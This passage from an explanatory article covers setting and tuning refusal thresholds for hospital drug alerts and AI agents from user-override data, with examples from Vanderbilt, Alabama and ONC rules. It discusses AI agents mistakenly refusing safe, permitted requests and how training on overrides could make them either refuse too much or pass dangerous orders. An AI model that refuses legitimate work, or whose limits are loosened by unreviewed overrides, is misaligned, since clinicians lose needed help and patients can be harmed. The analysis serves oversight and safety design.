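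The audit also provides the missing numbers for the formula. People overrode 90 of the 170 correct refusals, so *a* is 53%, and 810 of the 830 mistaken ones, so *b* is about 98%. With the same costs as before, the threshold is 1.2%. The agent can be more cautious than the basic rule suggests, even though people overrode 90% of its refusals, because these users are fairly good at telling correct refusals from mistaken ones.

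That conclusion rests on only five wrong overrides among the 50 reviewed. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 22%, so the true number of wrong overrides could be anywhere from 30 to 196. Even if the other estimates are exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.9%. Reviewing 200 overrides instead of 50 would roughly halve the uncertainty.

The average can also hide which refusals to drop. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 refusals were borderline and only 5 of those were correct, while the other 500 included 165 correct ones. The borderline group would be right 1% of the time, below the 1.2% threshold. Dropping it would halve the number of refusals and lose 5 of the 170 correct ones. The reviewers would need to sample the borderline cases separately to find this.

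The audit doesn't cover requests that the agent carried out, so the reviewers should also sample those that fell just below the threshold. If many of them are dangerous, the threshold is too high, even if refusals annoy users. The audit also counts a refusal as accepted when the user did the job by hand without reporting it, so a hospital should look for those cases before it draws the samples.

This kind of work can be affordable. At the hospital in Leuven, a half-time pharmacist post covers the whole daily checking service, and reviewing overrides is only one part of it.

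### How hospitals have tuned their alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC), where RaDonda Vaught had worked, began a programme called Clickbusters in 2020, according to VUMC (2022). Staff volunteers each reviewed some of the alerts in the hospital's records system. They removed some, changed when others appeared or who saw them, and left some alone because they already worked well. The programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided whether to make each recommended change.

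By that July, the programme had cut weekly alerts by 49,000, or 10%, from about 488,000, according to *VUMC’s ‘Clickbusters’ program targets EHR fatigue, reduces alerts by 10%* in Becker's Hospital Review. McCoy (2022) reports in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that after two rounds the volunteers had reviewed 84 alerts and the weekly reduction had passed 70,000, or 15.43%.

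These results count alerts, not injuries, so they can't show whether the hospital lost any warnings it needed. The programme also awarded points and prizes for a volunteer's overall impact on the system. These rewards probably helped with recruitment, but they are risky if impact mainly means fewer alerts. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Adam Wright, who directs the informatics centre behind the programme, said the goal was better alerts rather than simply fewer. A score that gave credit for finding a missing alert would match that goal more closely.

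A few alerts can cause much of the nuisance. Community Health Network, a group of nine hospitals in Indiana, removed about five million alerts a year by changing six alert types, according to Health Exec's *Indiana hospitals reduce nuisance alerts by 77% with medication decision support software*. The 77% in the title depends on which alerts the network counted as nuisances. Still, a hospital with limited time should start with its most frequent alerts.

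#### Angry comments

Users' override comments often reveal which alerts are broken. In *Cranky comments*, Skye Aaron and colleagues (2019) examined 120 alert rules that had each attracted at least ten typed override comments, and judged 62 of them to be broken. Ranking the rules by the angry words in their comments picked out the broken ones much better than ranking them by the number of comments, which did no better than chance.

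An AI agent will probably produce more of this material than a drug alert does, because people who disagree with a refusal tend to argue with the agent. Their anger is a good way to choose which refusals to review first, but a bad way to decide which ones to drop, because people also get angry at correct refusals.

#### Allergies to drugs the patient already takes

Doctors at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were about related drugs. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, checked whether the patients had received the prescribed drug before. The patient had received it before in 70% of the alerts, and in 52% had received it after the allergy went into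 their record.

Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. They did not switch any off, so nobody knows yet what would happen if the hospital did. The lower figure is safer because a dose given before anyone recorded the allergy may be the one that caused the reaction. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient had no reaction to the drug.

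The useful information for identifying false alerts was in the patients' medication histories, not in the override rates. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the patient hadn't. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

By the paper's counts, doctors accepted only 1,074 of the alerts all year, and 718 of those were for drugs the patient had received before. Suppressing every alert of that kind would therefore remove two-thirds of the alerts that doctors accepted. Many of those may also have been unnecessary, but 718 charts are few enough to read before changing anything.

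#### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate a nurse enters. Many pumps compare the rate with a soft limit and a higher hard limit, which work like soft and hard stops. Pump logs are unusually useful for tuning these limits because they can hold both the rate the nurse first entered and the rate the pump finally used.

Suppose the soft limit for a drug is 10 units an hour. If nurses keep overriding the alert to enter 12, and the hospital's own protocol allows 12, the limit is too low. If a nurse enters 100 and then changes it to 10, the alert has probably caught a misplaced decimal point. Say there are 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are for rates between 10 and 12 that the protocol allows, and 40 of the other 100 are for typing errors. Raising the limit to 12 removes the 900 alerts and still catches all 40 errors, so the share of alerts that catch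 an error rises from 4% to 40%.

Wong and colleagues found that some dose alerts in Boston's ordering software used limits that contradicted the hospital's own rules. The overrides only showed which limits to review, and the evidence for changing them came from the guidelines and the patients' charts.

### What American software must export

A hospital can't do any of this tuning if it can't get the data out of its software. In the United States, hospitals can use records software in certain Medicare programmes only if it is federally certified. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria.

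ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires software to let users give feedback on decision support electronically, and to let selected staff export that feedback in a form that a computer can process. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback the user provided, the user, the date and the location.

The requirement is still in force and appears likely to survive a large cut in the rules. ONC published the final version of that cut on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The proposed version kept the paragraph on feedback data and changed only its letter (Federal Register, 2025). The removals that Pennic (2026) lists in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* do not include that paragraph.

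ONC is instead removing developers' duty to tell users about their predictive tools, including the data behind them and how well they perform, and to manage the tools' risks. ONC argued in the proposal that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at this information. Nonalgorithmic replies that the information's real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee the software. Those staff also need to know a tool's tested accuracy to choose a sensible threshold, and from 28 December they will have to ask for it in the contract.

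The feedback rule is much less useful for AI agents than it sounds. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) applies it to "evidence-based" interventions, which follow fixed rules drawn from guidelines. ONC treats predictive tools as a separate category, which would probably include a language model's refusal. Checks for drug interactions and allergies also have their own certification criterion, so the rule may not cover the alerts that doctors override most often.

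The minimum list also doesn't record which patient was involved, so a hospital can't match an override to the chart, the blood test or the repeat prescription two hours later. To set a threshold, the hospital would also need the estimated risk, the threshold in force and the model version. Nonalgorithmic urges hospitals to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Review time matters because a 20-second review and a 20-minute one should not count equally as evidence.

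### Models that learn from overrides

A developer could train the next version of the agent on logged overrides, labelling each overridden refusal as a mistake and each accepted one as correct. In the audit above, this would mislabel 110 of the 1,000 refusals (11%). Of those errors, 90 would fall on the 170 dangerous requests, so the model would learn to treat more than half of the dangerous requests as safe.

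The errors also compound. Suppose doctors make 100 dangerous requests for co-trimoxazole with warfarin, the agent refuses them all, and doctors override 80 of the refusals, mostly by promising to monitor. A model trained on those overrides learns to draft the order. The next month, all 100 orders go through, including the 20 that a refusal would have stopped. The log now looks perfect because there are no refusals left to override, so training on it won't correct the mistake.

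Accepted refusals can cause the opposite problem. In the audit, 20 of the 100 accepted refusals were mistaken, and the users had given up or gone elsewhere. Training on those mistaken refusals would teach the agent to keep refusing safe requests, and users would learn to stop asking.

Repeat prescriptions distort the training data further unless the developer counts each decision once. The model could also learn the habits of a few prescribers who override often and apply them to everyone else's patients.

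Developers can avoid most of this by training on reviewers' verdicts instead of on the overrides, with each verdict weighted as in the audit. The reviewers' errors will still get into the model, so developers should test each new version on a separate set of cases judged by different people. When a new version stops refusing some kind of request, developers should keep the old version running in hidden mode for a while and have someone review a sample of the requests it would have refused.

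### The pressure to loosen

Thresholds set from override data tend to loosen over time. Users notice a mistaken refusal at once and can complain about it, but a missed danger may not hurt a patient until weeks later, and nobody will complain that an alert was removed. A committee that hears mainly from users will therefore see many reasons to loosen limits and few to tighten them. Each change may look reasonable by itself, even though together they loosen the limits much more than anyone would have approved.

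If the hospital drops any refusal that people override more than 90% of the time, a department can also get rid of a refusal it dislikes by overriding it every time. This can happen without anyone planning it. The steam-train crews who bypassed their brakes weren't trying to change the rules, but a company that set its limits by override counts might have concluded that the brake demand was useless.

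Loosening thresholds is often right, since most drug alerts are wrong and it can take hundreds to prevent one injury. To correct the bias, reviewers should look equally hard for evidence that limits are too loose. Each review should include a sample of dangerous actions the system missed, and a stricter limit should be a possible outcome. Penda adjusted its red alerts in both directions.

### Limits that override counts cannot change

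A small sample of overrides can miss mistakes, which matters most when those mistakes are serious. If reviewers read 50 overrides and find nothing wrong, as many as 6% of all such overrides could still be wrong. Leuven's pharmacists found nothing to correct in 57 overrides for droperidol or pimozide, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, even a tiny rate of dangerous actions can be too high. If *H* is 10,000 instead of 100 and *D* is still 2, the basic rule gives a threshold of 0.02%, or one dangerous action in 5,000. Showing that the risk is below that level would take around 15,000 reviews with no wrong overrides, and a hospital may not see that many cases in decades. Its staff could override such a refusal for years without harming anyone, and the record would seem to prove that the refusal was pointless.

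Some refusals should therefore have a fixed limit, a threshold that no number of overrides can change by itself. A fixed limit restricts who can change the rule, so a doctor might still be free to override the refusal, unless there is also a hard stop restricting who can get past it. Fixed limits best suit refusals where the harm would be severe and irreversible, where it would fall on someone other than the person overriding, and where a safer alternative is usually available. Giving a paralysing drug to a patient who isn't on a ventilator meets all three conditions.

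If a fixed limit is wrong, it stays wrong, and people will find ways around it. The Philadelphia hard stop seemed sensible in theory but caused delays, which would have continued at a hospital that could not change its limits.

A high override rate should be enough to start a review of a fixed limit, but loosening the limit should require evidence that overrides can't provide, such as new research on the drug, incident reports pooled from many hospitals, or a chart review large enough to detect the harm in question. The person who approves the change should not be someone whose performance is measured by the number of alerts. If there is evidence that the limit itself is causing harm, such as the missed treatment in Philadelphia, the hospital should be able to suspend the limit the same day and review it afterwards.
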